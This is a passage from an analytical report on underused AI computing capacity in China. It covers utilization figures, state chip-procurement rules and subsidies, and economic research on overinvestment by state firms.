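| Sinnet, a data-centre company | About 60% of racks filled | 科技四少 |
| Unnamed park in western China | Under 50% used, with under 20% of racks filled in a new hall | 赛格大道 |
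| Unnamed western centre for about 1,000 chips | Under 50% of racks filled, under 30% of installed servers used | 心智观察所 |

The successful operators are named but the worst performers are not, so these examples are weak evidence of how common each kind is. CAICT had also chosen Lichuan as one of its model cases for 2025.

The largest technology companies report a shortage of chips. Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, told investors that almost no card in Alibaba Cloud's servers was idle, according to 赛格大道. Wu has a reason to emphasize this, since full servers help justify Alibaba's heavy spending. But Alibaba's competitors are also behaving as if they were short of chips. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, SemiAnalysis, 2026) reports that Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu together more than doubled their capital spending in the second quarter of 2026 from a year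 earlier, to $20 billion, and that all three spent more cash than they took in.

Everlyn and colleagues at SemiAnalysis mapped more than 1,000 data centres belonging to over 60 Chinese operators, building by building, and found more than 24 gigawatts of capacity. Another 20 gigawatts or so have planned opening dates. They call "China is empty" a lazy assumption, and note that published estimates of the country's capacity differ 15-fold. A percentage of idle capacity means little when analysts disagree that much about the total. JPMorganChase, for example, uses an International Energy Agency figure of 31.9 gigawatts, a third more than SemiAnalysis found.

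SemiAnalysis's data make the bank's estimate that 80 percent of capacity is idle very hard to believe. ByteDance alone occupies about a fifth of the data-centre capacity that Chinese builders have delivered. If four-fifths of that capacity were idle, ByteDance would account for all the capacity in use, leaving none for Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu, Huawei, the state telephone companies or anyone else. A tenant can occupy a building without running every machine in it, but the other companies plainly run data centres too.

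SemiAnalysis sells access to this database, which is more valuable when the market is booming. Still, Everlyn and colleagues admit that vacancy rates are high and that developers are competing hard on price. They attribute this to the industry having developed by renting small amounts of space to many customers, while AI companies want very large sites. Their gigawatt figures cover all kinds of data centres, so they can show that a building has a tenant but not how heavily its AI chips are used.

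By November 2026, people in the industry were describing both a surplus and a shortage of computing power. Yicai Global's *China's Computing Power Sector Faces Resource Mismatch, Experts Say* (2026) quotes Zheng Zheng, a manager at a Shanghai network company, as saying the two "exist at the same time, which is the real problem". Xie Rendong of Tencent Financial Cloud told the same conference that demand was growing three times as fast as supply. In July, Liang (2026) had reported in *China faces AI compute divide as advanced capacity falls short* that advanced chips were scarce while part of the older and weaker capacity was underused.

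### Why customers can't use the idle chips

Zheng attributes the split to mismatches in chip type, place and time. Chip type probably matters most. Training a model with hundreds of billions of parameters takes a cluster of about 10,000 high-end chips, according to CAICT's study, so a local centre with a thousand is too small. CAICT considers centres of around 100 PFLOPS, equal to about 100 H100s, sufficient for fine-tuning smaller models and for inference. Many local centres are therefore big enough for useful work, but not for what their planners intended. 心智观察所 notes that local governments planned for training in 2023 and 2024, before most companies decided to adapt existing models. Sixth Tone reports that only about 10 percent of the 144 companies that had registered to develop large language models in 2024 were still investing in large-scale training.

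Software then rules out some of the remaining customers. A company moving from Nvidia to a Chinese chip has to convert its models, tune them and retrain its engineers. 心智观察所 points out that the switch can cost more than the cheaper computing saves. A former manager at the AI company SenseTime told Pan that Chinese chips worked only with certain models. Meanwhile, the better Chinese chips are scarce. 赛格大道 estimates that the chipmaker SMIC can produce about 2.6 million AI chips in 2026, against demand for at least 4.2 million.

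Distance from users can't be the main reason Chinese companies avoid data centres in western China. Western provinces have cheap power, but most customers are in eastern cities, which have less spare power. The Strategist blames empty western centres on missing fibre-optic cables, high transmission costs and slow responses for users in the east. These problems matter for services that must respond almost instantly. But Chinese companies rent Nvidia chips in Malaysia, much farther from their users than most of western China.

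Plans for data centres in Inner Mongolia also suggest that a remote location alone does not keep customers away. Ulanqab, a city there that has cheap power and is fairly close to Beijing, had about 1.2 gigawatts of data centres online in 2025. By June 2026 it had 12.5 gigawatts in operation or planned, according to 赛格大道. That total includes planned centres, but companies would be unlikely to plan so much capacity in a region that customers avoided because of its location.

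Some chips sit idle everywhere because demand varies over the day. Zheng says customers aren't offered time-of-use prices that would encourage them to move work away from peak hours. Operators could fill the quiet hours with training and other jobs that can wait, and some already use the same chips for training and inference.

### How full are fleets elsewhere?

Nobody appears to publish a national occupancy rate for the United States or any other country with a large fleet of AI chips. The available evidence comes from individual companies and is mixed.

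Kokolis and colleagues report average occupancy of 83 and 85 percent for Meta's two research clusters. Meta's researchers share these clusters and queue for them, which keeps occupancy high. Blockworks reports that Cast AI, which sells software for reducing cloud costs, found that most of the GPUs in its study went unused most of the time. Cast AI blames hoarding, saying that high-end chips take so long to obtain that companies order more than they expect to need, then keep the surplus for fear of not getting the chips back later. Cast AI's business depends on such waste, and its findings may not apply to the largest AI developers.

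Rental prices can rise while many of the rented chips sit idle, because companies that hoard chips also sign contracts. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports a 40 percent rise in the price of renting an H100, as customers rushed to secure chips from American cloud companies. That shows strong demand for contracts, but not how many of the chips are in use. xAI's utilization was low while other companies were short of compute, until Anthropic rented Colossus 1.

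A rough calculation shows how much China's missing data matter. If CAICT's 36.8 percent applied to every chip in China, more than three-fifths of the fleet's time would go unused. But suppose that it applies only to the equivalent of 434,000 chips, that China has just the 2.7 million accelerators sold there in 2024, and that the others are 80 percent occupied, much like Meta's:

(0.16 × 36.8%) + (0.84 × 80%) ≈ 73%

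The 80 percent is an assumption, and the 2.7 million include many weak chips. Even so, the range from 37 to 73 percent is wide enough to make the published figure a poor guide to the country as a whole. If American fleets average 83 percent, the ratio of American to Chinese busy chips would be more than twice the ratio of installed chips at the low end of that range, but only about a seventh higher at the high end. Weighting chips by speed would probably shrink the Chinese loss, because the idle chips tend to be the slower ones.

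### Idle chips as a reserve

Some commentators argue that idle data centres are a reserve for later growth. Sixth Tone compares them with the "dark fiber" of the late 1990s, when American companies laid far more fibre-optic cable than they could use. By some estimates, 85 to 95 percent of it was unused after the dot-com crash. The unused cable later gave companies such as Google and Netflix cheap capacity, and Sixth Tone suggests that start-ups in western China could benefit from the idle centres in the same way.

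The comparison works better for buildings than for chips. Like a cable in the ground, a building's power supply stays useful for decades, and so, to a lesser extent, does its cooling. An empty hall with a grid connection is an advantage if China later obtains more chips, but a smaller one than it would be in America, because Chinese builders routinely finish a 100-megawatt data centre in under 12 months, according to Everlyn and colleagues.

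Chips lose their value quickly. 科技四少 notes that Nvidia now brings out a new generation about every 12 months. It also cites Hu Rong, the head of a state data company in Wuhu, who warns against speculating in GPUs as if they were houses. Wallstreetcn's *The Hidden World of China's Computing Power* (2025) describes buyers who never unpacked their Nvidia A100s, which were once worth nearly 100,000 yuan each. An A100's rated 16-bit speed is about an eighth of a GB200's. The world's AI compute doubles every nine months, so a chip left in its box for 18 months falls to a quarter of its original share of the total.

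A government might still want such a reserve in a crisis, for example if the United States cut off Chinese companies' access to rented chips abroad. The gap between CAICT's two figures is equivalent to about 274,000 chips idle all year. Idle chips could take over some inference fairly quickly where the software was ready. Combining them for a large training run would be much harder, because they are different makes and are spread across many centres.

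Chinese telephone companies are working on training models across separate computing centres. CAICT's study reports that China Unicom trained a model across sites 300 kilometres apart with at least 95 percent of the efficiency of a single cluster, and that China Mobile exceeded 98 percent with a 70-billion-parameter model. These were demonstrations by companies that run the networks themselves. They show that distance need not prevent joint training, but not that an operator could combine hundreds of local centres with different chips.

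Every operator needs some idle capacity to cover failures and sudden traffic. That might justify leaving a modest share of a fleet idle, but hardly the two-thirds that CAICT's figures imply.

### Putting idle chips to work

An idle centre first needs chips that form a stable cluster, software that runs the customer's models and a fast enough connection. Then customers need a way to find the capacity, compare prices and move their data and programs there. They also want guarantees about security and reliability. Zheng proposes judging a centre by the number of days between signing a contract and the customer's first production job running stably, which would reflect most of these obstacles.

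China's main response to idle capacity is a national computing network, which five government departments outlined at the end of 2023. The network carries data, models, jobs and scheduling instructions, and the work runs wherever chips are free, 心智观察所 explains. Its monitoring and scheduling platform is linked to about 70 percent of the country's AI computing capacity, according to 科技四少, but The Strategist maintains that China still has no unified, interoperable network. Both can be right, because the platform may show that a centre has free chips without being able to run a customer's job on them.

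City platforms show how big that difference can be. CAICT's study describes one in Wuxi, near Shanghai, that combines 20 computing centres with a total of 3,555 PFLOPS, or about 3,600 H100e if the figure is in 16-bit operations. It had served 17 companies and arranged sales worth 24 million yuan, which is less than a year's running costs at the western centre for a thousand chips. Shanghai's larger platform lists more than 18,000 PFLOPS, some of it from as far away as Xinjiang, but CAICT doesn't report how much of that customers have used.

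The government is also trying to limit new idle capacity. In October 2025, the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main planning agency, said companies should in principle not build large data centres outside the national hubs (科技四少). The Strategist reports a ban on new large centres in cities where existing ones operate below 50 percent. These rules can slow the growth of the surplus but don't make installed chips easier to use.

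Alibaba has reduced idle capacity within its own fleet using a system called Aegaeon, which its engineers presented at the 2025 Symposium on Operating Systems Principles. Alibaba's cloud service offers many models, and many of them receive only occasional requests. The company had reserved chips for each of these models, and those chips sat idle most of the time. Aegaeon lets several models share a chip and can switch between them after any token, so it doesn't have to finish one answer before starting another. In a deployment that served dozens of models, it reduced the number of GPUs needed from 1,192 to 213, or by 82 percent.

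Alibaba's engineers found that rarely used models took up 17.7 percent of the GPUs in the company's model marketplace but received only 1.35 percent of the requests. If Aegaeon saved 82 percent of those GPUs, the marketplace would need about 15 percent fewer overall. Alibaba couldn't cut its whole fleet by 82 percent, because popular models already keep their chips much busier and training jobs don't leave the same gaps between requests.

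Those waiting chips also qualify Wu's statement that almost no card is idle. A chip reserved for an unpopular model counts as allocated even if it is unused for most of the day, so Alibaba may well have had no unallocated cards and still been able to get more work from them. Alibaba benefits because it has other customers for the 979 chips it freed, whereas a local centre without customers might gain nothing from installing the same software.

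## How political aims shape chip purchases

An AI company buys chips because it expects to use them, but a Chinese local government can benefit from a computing centre as soon as it opens, whether or not the centre has customers. Many purchases begin with a national target and then pass through officials, lenders, builders and chip suppliers before anyone looks for a customer.

### From a national target to a building contract

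China's industry ministry and five other bodies set the main targets for 2023 to 2025 in the *Action Plan for the High-Quality Development of Computing Power Infrastructure* (2023). The plan called for 300 EFLOPS of computing power by 2025, 35 percent of it for AI, and for 50 intelligent computing centres. It gives yearly goals for eight indicators, including storage capacity and network speed, but none of them measures how much of the computing power is used.

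The planners knew about the problem. They wrote that building should follow demand, and asked for closer scrutiny of new projects where customers fill less than half the racks. *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025), a study for an Estonian think tank, reports that an earlier plan, for 2021 to 2023, had a target of 60 percent rack utilization.

Local governments turn the national targets into projects. The commentator 赛格大道 writes that officials are judged on investment, racks, PFLOPS and progress against the plan, while companies care about card-hours, stable clusters and the cost of producing a million tokens. A centre can do well on all the official measures before it has run any jobs. This is an interpretation, not a study of officials' careers, but local plans are consistent with it. Of China's 293 prefecture-level cities, 119 mention AI in their latest five-year plans. Zhongwei, a city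 in the western region of Ningxia, aims for 800 EFLOPS at 16 bits by 2027, although the whole region had 31 at the end of 2024. Zhongwei's target is almost a third of the national total for September 2026, and Hanso doubts that it is feasible.

Public money makes building cheaper. In its plan, MIIT encourages local governments to combine subsidies, loans and guarantees, and tells national investment funds to take a leading role. According to Free Malaysia Today's *China bans foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres* (2025), a Reuters review of tenders found more than $100 billion of state funding for AI data centres since 2021. Support during construction rewards spending, but an AI company benefits more from a low hourly price for working computer time. Local-government investment companies often bear the risk, and 赛格大道 describes them as already deep in debt. Work at one Guangzhou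 centre stopped in early 2026 because shareholders hadn't paid in their capital.

State-owned telephone companies do much of the data center building in China. They accounted for more than half of the large tenders in the first seven months of 2026, according to *China accelerates data center expansion as the West faces mounting opposition* (Wu, 2026). Builders won at least 158 contracts worth over 100 million yuan each in that period, totaling more than 113 billion yuan.

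Local governments may account for only a small part of the spending. ChinaTalk cites 2024 estimates of 130 billion yuan for Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu together, 84.5 billion for two telephone companies, and at least 27.5 billion for local governments and other state firms over about ten months. The last group's share is roughly a tenth of the total. Both the local and private figures are very incomplete, and the private ones leave out ByteDance and Huawei. Bad local centres can therefore be common without making up most of China's AI compute.

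Small places are taking part too. The table combines projects described by 赛格大道, Hanso and Chen (2026), in *Backlash vs boom*.

| Place | Project | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| Shatian, a town in Guangdong | Computing park on a barren island, due by 2030 | 100 billion yuan |
| Qingyang, a city in Gansu | Centre designed for 100,000 chips, begun in July 2026 | 5.1 billion yuan |
| Jiashan, a county in Zhejiang | 15,000 PFLOPS in the first phase, to double when complete | 5 billion yuan |
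| Shuanghe, a city in Xinjiang | Planned 5,000 PFLOPS, near the border with Kazakhstan | 2.3 billion yuan |
| Dong'e, a county in Shandong | Planned computing centre | 1.5 billion yuan |

A site's designed capacity shouldn't be counted as installed chips. Qingyang's budget works out to 51,000 yuan for each of its 100,000 planned chips, about half of what an Nvidia A100 once cost, and the budget also has to cover the buildings. The money probably covers the site and the power supply, leaving most of the chips for someone else to buy.

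Wu reports that nationwide investment in AI computing projects reached 728.8 billion yuan in the first three quarters of 2026. Only 13.6 percent of the projects were operating, and 71.6 percent were still being planned or prepared. Wu expects many to open in 2027. A forecaster who converted the full sum into a chip count would include many chips that nobody has ordered.

### Which chips a builder may buy

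An AI company would choose chips by cost, software and availability, but a builder with public money also has to consider which country they come from. In November 2025, Reuters reported that Chinese regulators had required new data centres with any state funding to use only domestic AI chips. Projects less than 30 percent complete had to remove installed foreign chips or cancel planned purchases, while regulators would decide case by case on projects further along. One private company in the northwest had already suspended a centre that would have used Nvidia chips.

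The two unnamed sources didn't know whether the order covered the whole country. Global Trade Alert's *China* (2025), an entry in a database of trade restrictions, lists the order as in force with no end date, but the entry dates from the week of the announcement. A later plan also favors Chinese technology. *China drafts a $295bn AI data-centre plan to shut out Nvidia* (Constantin, 2026) describes a five-year national network that would run on 80 percent Chinese technology, though the plan was still a draft in June 2026.

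Private companies face looser rules that have changed several times. Beijing discouraged purchases of Nvidia chips during 2025 and banned certain models that September. In December 2025, President Trump allowed Nvidia to sell China the H200, a much better chip than the H20, but Chinese officials delayed imports. By July 2026 they were prepared to approve limited purchases by companies that explained how many chips they needed and why. The total might be under 200,000 chips, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026).

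권 (2026) reports in *중, 알리바바·딥시크에 엔비디아 H200 구매 허용 추진* that companies could use these H200s only for training and would have to run inference on Chinese chips. That division makes some engineering sense, because crashes, slow links and immature software do more damage in training than in inference. Analysts quoted in *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) saw the purchases as temporary relief for training, with self-sufficiency still the aim.

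ByteDance and Tencent each received 10,000 H200s in August, according to a Financial Times report summarized in *China reportedly allows ByteDance and Tencent to import 10,000 H200 chips* (Moon, 2026). *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) notes that their American licences are thought to cover up to 100,000 chips per company, but that most of those chips must stay outside mainland China.

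According to Reuters, about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong in November because Beijing hadn't approved large-scale imports. They have the arithmetic speed of 600,000 H100s, a third of what Zakaria's figures imply for all the chips inside China. A sales-based count that treated shipment to Hong Kong as delivery to China would include them all.

Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia also cut electricity bills by up to half for large data centres that use domestic chips and no foreign ones, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *China, subsidies to reduce bills for those not using Nvidia Ai chips*. Semafor's *China slashes big data centers' electric bills* (2025) links the discounts to complaints about power costs after the September ban. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese provinces offer steep power discounts to AI companies using China-made chips* gives a price of about 0.4 yuan per kilowatt-hour and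 mentions cash grants large enough to run a centre for about a year.

The discount can more than cancel out the higher power use. TechChannel News' *China cuts data centre energy costs to rev up homegrown chip adoption* puts the consumption of Chinese chips at 30 to 50 percent above the H20's. If that means electricity for the same work, the cost relative to an H20 at the full price is:

1.3 × 0.5 = 0.65

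1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75

With the subsidy, the operator's electricity bill is 25 to 35 percent lower with the less efficient chip than with the more efficient one. The operator receives little of this subsidy unless the chips are running, since an idle chip uses little power. But the discount is the same whether the running chips are producing useful answers or waiting for data.

### More capacity on paper

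Rules that favor domestic chips can raise a country's total of H100-equivalents (H100e) even if the number of chips stays the same. By rated speed, replacing 10,000 H20s with 10,000 Ascend 910Cs would raise the total from about 1,500 H100e to about 8,000. The 910Cs would be much better for training if the software worked well. But a 910C reads its memory at about 3.2 terabytes a second, compared with 4.0 for an H20, so a service with few users per chip could answer a fifth more slowly after the switch.

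The 910C compares less favourably with better Nvidia chips. A planner who wants a rated capacity of 10,000 H100-equivalents could buy 10,000 H200s or 12,500 910Cs. DeepSeek estimates that a 910C performs 60 percent as well as an H100, so the 12,500 chips would do the work of about 7,500 H100s. A centre that bought 910Cs would therefore have a quarter more chips than one that bought H200s, but would do about a quarter less work at the same rated capacity.

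Replacing foreign chips, such as Nvidia's, in unfinished data centres can also inflate a count based on sales, because the records include both the original chips and their replacements, although only one set is installed there. Counting both is correct if the owner resells the original chips to a company that uses them, but the count is too high if they go into storage.

### Finding customers afterwards

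The builder has usually met its contract once the machines work, but customers need more, particularly if they want to train a large model. An Lin, a research director at Alibaba Cloud, distinguishes three kinds of "10,000-GPU cluster" in comments that ChinaTalk translates. In a fake cluster, a company owns 10,000 chips but keeps them in several data centres. In a pseudo-cluster, the chips share a building but work on separate models. A true cluster can use all 10,000 chips to train one model.

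A true cluster, a pseudo-cluster and a set of chips spread across separate cities add the same amount to a national chip count if they have the same number of chips, but only the true cluster can carry out the largest training runs. The labels understate how useful the other two are for other work. A pseudo-cluster that trains five smaller models may be in use all day, and chips in separate cities can serve users well. Alibaba Cloud also has an interest in the distinction, because it rents out professionally run clusters.

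The location of data centres is another political choice. "Eastern Data, Western Computing", which Beijing launched in February 2022, sends computing work from the crowded east to inland regions with cheap power, cheap land and cooler weather. The plan designated eight regional hubs with ten data centre clusters. Hanso reports that by June 2024 direct investment in the hubs had passed 43.5 billion yuan and total investment had passed 200 billion yuan, with part of the money coming from central funds and long-term government bonds.

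The programme rewards a region for hosting capacity, but customers also have to connect to it. Hanso cites a Beijing industry association's finding that only 34 to 41 percent of racks were filled in the Gui'an, Qingyang and Zhongwei clusters. Some people in the industry call the result "Eastern Data, Western Storage", because many centres store files and do little computing. Data from Qingyang travels west to Lanzhou before heading east. A private one-gigabit-per-second line costs about 160,000 yuan a month, which can be three-quarters of the cost of a job.

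That cost matters for jobs that move a lot of data and do little arithmetic, but it can't explain why a company would avoid training a language model in the west. At about four bytes per token, the 23.8 trillion tokens used for Reflection's Beam model would take up about 95 terabytes. Sending them over that line would take nine days and cost less than 50,000 yuan.

Local governments have tried to attract users after buying the chips. Sixth Tone reports that a new centre in Zhengzhou gave local technology companies free computing vouchers. Other governments have asked cloud companies to rent their idle chips. Vouchers can increase chip use, but they don't show whether anyone would pay for the service.

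### The case for buying early

The best argument for domestic chips is security of supply. Washington can restrict exports and could also restrict the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. A slower chip that a company can keep is then worth more than a faster one it can't get. But buying from Huawei only reduces China's dependence on foreign suppliers. A Huawei representative admitted in 2024 that Ascend 910 chips relied on memory from South Korea's SK hynix.

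Early purchases may also improve Chinese chips by giving engineers practice with them. Some industry experts quoted by ChinaTalk expected a wasteful transition of three to five years, while others thought the waste was acceptable if it led to a mature domestic system. Since then, China Telecom, one of the state-owned buyers, has trained a large model on Ascend chips, and DeepSeek now serves users on them.

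State orders probably helped Huawei. China Mobile alone sought more than 9,200 Ascend servers in two tenders, or roughly 37,000 to 74,000 chips, which gave Huawei a large customer when many developers preferred Nvidia. But engineers learn by running jobs and fixing what breaks, so Huawei's programmers learn almost nothing from a cluster that is shut down in a county with no AI companies, even though Huawei earns revenue from the sale.

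Supporters also argue that capacity built ahead of demand will fill up later. Chinese centres supplied 1.7 billion card-hours in the first half of 2024 and customers used 560 million, according to figures in ChinaTalk. For 2025, CAICT reports 3.8 billion supplied and 1.4 billion used. If both sets cover the same centres, and the 2024 figures are doubled to estimate the full year, use grew by 25 percent and supply by 12 percent, which means use is slowly catching up. Token use grew far faster, so most of the new demand seems to have been met by other chips or more efficient software.

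Some sites have done much better, such as a Huawei-based cluster in Shenzhen with a reported booking rate of 92 percent. Shenzhen is Huawei's home city and has many potential customers, so the cluster's success may not transfer to a remote county. Booking rates also measure capacity sold rather than chips in use. Even so, the cluster is good evidence that customers will accept domestic chips when the location and technical support are right.

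Ulanqab, in Inner Mongolia, is a better test of inland building. Local government support and cheap power have attracted large technology companies. CNA's *China's 'potato capital' cultivates new crop of data centres* (2026) describes data centres replacing potato farms there and raises doubts about the water supply in a region prone to drought. Most of the city's 12.5 gigawatts may not have been built yet, so the boom is better evidence of where companies want to build than of how heavily they use their chips. Huawei's Horinger campus also lies in one of the programme's official clusters. The successful inland sites have a large company that intends to use them, which matters more than state encouragement.

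### Public computing in other countries

India's government has tied its support more closely to use. Under the IndiaAI Mission, which the cabinet approved in March 2024, private cloud companies own the chips and the government pays up to 40 percent of approved users' computing bills. By late 2025 the companies had offered about 38,000 GPUs. Idle chips cost the government little, but the 38,000 figure includes any that nobody has rented.

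The European Union's AI factories are closer to the Chinese model, since public money pays for the machines. By October 2025 the EU had selected 19 sites, most of them linked to publicly funded supercomputers, where start-ups and small companies can apply for free computing time. That helps firms that can't afford to rent chips. A company that suddenly gains many customers may still prefer a commercial cloud, because it can't wait for a decision on its application.

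State-backed companies in the Gulf have looked for large foreign customers before building. In 2025, Abu Dhabi's G42 announced Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt project, with OpenAI and Oracle, which are to operate it. A committed customer makes empty data halls less likely, but a count by location would include the project's chips in the United Arab Emirates' total even if they mainly serve an American company.

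### Attempts to restrain building

China has been trying to stop wasteful projects since at least 2024. That year, according to the Chinese outlet TMTPost, the National Development and Reform Commission stopped approving energy quotas for new data centres, but it could make exceptions for centres that used Huawei chips and were in the national hubs. In October 2025 it issued a rule against large centres outside the hubs. The utilization target for 2025 was 60 percent, the same figure as in the plan for 2021 to 2023.

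Some local governments have dealt with the cause more directly by changing what they pay for. A contract worth about 200 million yuan in Dezhou, Shandong, requires the builder to operate the centre for at least five years and earn a minimum annual revenue from computing. Zhongwei now rewards builders only after they have found customers and installed equipment for them. The industry ministry has also approved trials in six cities to put small, scattered centres to better use through cloud services.

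China has kept building intelligent computing centres despite the limits. By June 2026 it had more than 500 in use and almost 400 more planned or under construction, and counties such as Tuoli in Xinjiang and Guangnan in Yunnan have opened small ones. The government's aims also conflict. A 2024 plan for greener data centres called for an end to local electricity discounts for heavy users, yet by November 2025 three provinces were halving bills for centres that bought Chinese chips.

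## Overinvestment by state firms: the economic evidence

For about two decades, economists have studied how state ownership affects the return on investment in Chinese manufacturing, some of them with data on more than 200,000 firms. They generally find that state firms get less out of their capital than private firms do. Reports of empty computing centres don't establish whether there is such a general pattern, or how large the effect is. If AI chips followed the same pattern as manufacturing, China would probably lose something like a fifth of its usable compute, far less than the boldest claims about idle capacity imply.

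### Measuring overinvestment

A firm overinvests when it spends more than its growth prospects justify. Nobody can observe the justified amount, so researchers estimate it from the behaviour of other firms. A widely used method, which the accounting researcher Scott Richardson published in 2006, first subtracts the spending that merely maintains existing assets, using depreciation as a rough measure. A regression across many firms then predicts the rest, called new investment, from each firm's growth prospects, cash, debt, size, age and past investment. The residual is what the prediction fails to explain:

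residual = actual new investment − predicted new investment

Suppose a company with assets of 10 billion yuan invests 1.5 billion in a year, and 600 million of that replaces worn-out equipment, so its new investment is 900 million. If the regression predicts 500 million for a company like this one, the residual of 400 million, or 4 percent of assets, counts as overinvestment.

A company can have a positive residual without being wasteful, for example because it has just signed a large customer or foresees demand before the stock market does. The method can also miss waste. The residuals average zero across the sample, so if every firm bought twice as many chips as it needed, the method would find no overinvestment on average. Past investment is also one of the predictors, so overspending every year raises a firm's predicted investment and shrinks its residual.

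Richardson found that overinvestment was concentrated in firms with the most free cash flow, and took this as a sign that managers spend spare money instead of returning it to shareholders. Bergstresser (2006), in *Discussion of “Overinvestment of free cash flow”*, agrees that firms' investment follows their cash too closely, but finds the evidence about the cause unconvincing. A firm that can't get a loan would also invest more when it had more cash, even if all its projects were good.

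That ambiguity matters in China, where private firms often struggle to borrow, so some invest less than they should. If they are the benchmark, a state firm that invests the right amount will appear to overinvest.

### What state capital earns

A simpler approach is to compare what each kind of firm earns on its capital. *Underutilized Capital* (Dollar and Wei, 2007) reports a 2005 survey of 12,400 manufacturing firms in 120 Chinese cities. Only 8 percent of the firms were majority state-owned, but they were large and held about a third of the capital. The paper calculates the return as value added minus pay, divided by the capital stock. The median was 63 percent for private firms, 52 percent for majority state-owned firms and 37 percent for wholly state-owned ones. These figures are high because they are before tax and depreciation. State firms also had lower returns than private firms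 in the same industry and region.

They estimate that if state firms' capital earned more, China could cut its investment by about 6 percent of GDP without slowing growth. They also find that capital allocation favoured the western provinces, although returns there were the lowest in the country. Beijing's programme to move computing west could repeat that pattern, though cheap electricity gives data centres a better reason to locate there than most factories had.

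A firm can earn a low return on capital even when its machines are busy. A factory with 100 million yuan of capital and 103 million of value added earns a return of 63 percent if it pays its workers 40 million. If it employs more people than it needs and pays them 66 million, its return is 37 percent, although the machines are just as busy. Dollar and Wei note that many state firms overhire to keep unemployment down. Data centres employ few people relative to their cost, so this part of the gap in returns probably matters much less for chips.

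Chen, Tang and colleagues (2011), in *Government intervention and investment efficiency*, find that Chinese state firms adjust their investment to opportunities significantly less than other firms do. Top executives with a government background made state firms' investment even less efficient, but had no such effect in other firms. A weak response to opportunities can mean investing too little when they are good as well as too much when they are poor.

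*State Capitalism vs Private Enterprise* (2021) examines how 211 state and 76 private business groups divided capital among their member companies from 2004 to 2013. It measures each member's opportunities by Tobin's Q, roughly a company's market value divided by the cost of its assets. Private groups gave more capital to members with a higher Q, while state groups gave them less, according to an earlier version of the paper. Because Q depends on share prices, a group would look inefficient if it backed a good company before investors recognized the company's value. State groups probably didn't do this often enough to explain the whole result.

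Hao and Lu (2017), in *The Impact of Government Intervention on Corporate Investment Allocations and Efficiency*, find that government intervention also increases firms' spending on fixed assets and reduces their research and development. For an AI company, that would mean more chips and fewer of the engineers who make them useful. These effects appear mainly in firms that belong to local governments, and much less in those that belong to the central government. The large telephone companies belong to the central government, so they may not behave like a county investment company.

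### The cost to the whole economy

Low returns at state firms reduce the economy's output only if the same resources could produce more elsewhere. Hsieh and Klenow (2008), in *Misallocation and Manufacturing TFP in China and India*, explain this with two imaginary firms that use identical technology. One has political connections and borrows cheaply, perhaps from a state bank, while the other pays high interest to informal lenders. The connected firm keeps buying machines until the last one earns barely more than its low interest rate, but the other stops much sooner. Moving a machine from the connected firm to the other would raise total output without any new investment.

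To find such gaps in real data, Hsieh and Klenow calculate each firm's revenue productivity:

revenue productivity = value added ÷ (capital^α × wage bill^(1−α))

α measures how much capital contributes to output in that industry. In the model, all firms in an industry have the same revenue productivity unless a subsidy, tax or other distortion interferes, because a more productive firm expands until its falling price offsets its advantage. Low revenue productivity therefore suggests that a firm has more capital and labour than it would in an undistorted market.

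The loss to the industry grows with the spread of these figures. If productivity follows a particular bell-shaped pattern, the relationship is:

log(actual productivity) = log(productivity without distortions) − (σ ÷ 2) × variance of log(revenue productivity)

The symbol σ stands for how readily customers switch between firms' products. Hsieh and Klenow set it at 3, the low end of published estimates.

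The Chinese data come from a government survey for 1998 to 2005 that covers all state-owned industrial firms and other firms with revenue above 5 million yuan. In 2005, a firm at the 75th percentile had 2.3 times the revenue productivity of one at the 25th, compared with 1.7 times in the United States. If China had narrowed its spread to the American level, its manufacturers would have produced 50 percent more in 1998 and 30 percent more in 2005 with the same capital and labour.

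These estimates are rough. Hsieh and Klenow admit that errors in the Chinese data could account for some of the spread. The choice of σ matters even more. Removing all differences within industries, rather than only the excess over the American level, would have raised productivity in 2005 by 87 percent if σ is 3 and 184 percent if σ is 5.

State firms had 41 percent lower revenue productivity than private domestic ones. That happens to match the gap between the medians for wholly state-owned and private firms in Dollar and Wei's survey, but revenue productivity is a different measure that counts labour as well as capital. Ownership explained only a little over 5 percent of the total variation in revenue productivity. Most of the misallocation was between firms with the same kind of owner, so a forecaster who sorts chips by state or private ownership would miss most of the differences in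 how well companies use them.

The state firms also improved. Their share of the firms in the survey fell from 29 percent in 1998 to 8 percent in 2005, as the government sold some and others closed. By 2005 the gap between the remaining state firms and private firms had narrowed, partly because the worst had gone and partly because the rest had become more productive. Hsieh and Klenow attribute 39 percent of the improvement in China's allocation of resources over those years to this narrowing. Dollar and Wei found that many of the remaining state firms were profitable. A discount based on data from the 1990s would therefore have been too large even for 2005, and there is little reason to expect one based on 2005 data to fit the telephone companies of 2026.

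### Shipyards and solar panels

Shipbuilding is a closer parallel to the computing centres, because the Chinese government set out to make the country's industry the largest in the world and subsidized new capacity. In *Industrial Policy Implementation*, Barwick, Kalouptsidi and Zahur (2025) use data from 1998 to 2014 to model how shipbuilders decide to enter the industry, expand, produce and leave. They can then estimate what the same firms would have done under other policies.

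The policy achieved its main aim. Barwick and colleagues' *China's Industrial Policy*, an earlier version of the study, finds that the policy greatly increased investment, the entry of new firms and China's world market share. The policy also left the industry more fragmented and with more idle capacity.

The results depended heavily on the kind of subsidy. Subsidies for production and investment could be justified if the aim was market share, while subsidies for new entrants were wasteful. Yet most of the support went to new entrants, according to *Industrial policy* (2019), a column by the same three economists. The government's "white list" of firms to support also left out the most efficient ones.

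Paying for a computing centre in a county that has never had one is much like an entry subsidy. Paying part of a customer's computing bill, as India does, is closer to a production subsidy, because the government pays only when somebody uses the chips. If the shipbuilding results apply, China would get more computing from the same budget by expanding centres that are already busy. Barwick and colleagues also conclude that China's government could have reduced the waste in shipbuilding by spending more on subsidies in slumps and less in booms. Chinese governments are now subsidizing chip purchases during a boom.

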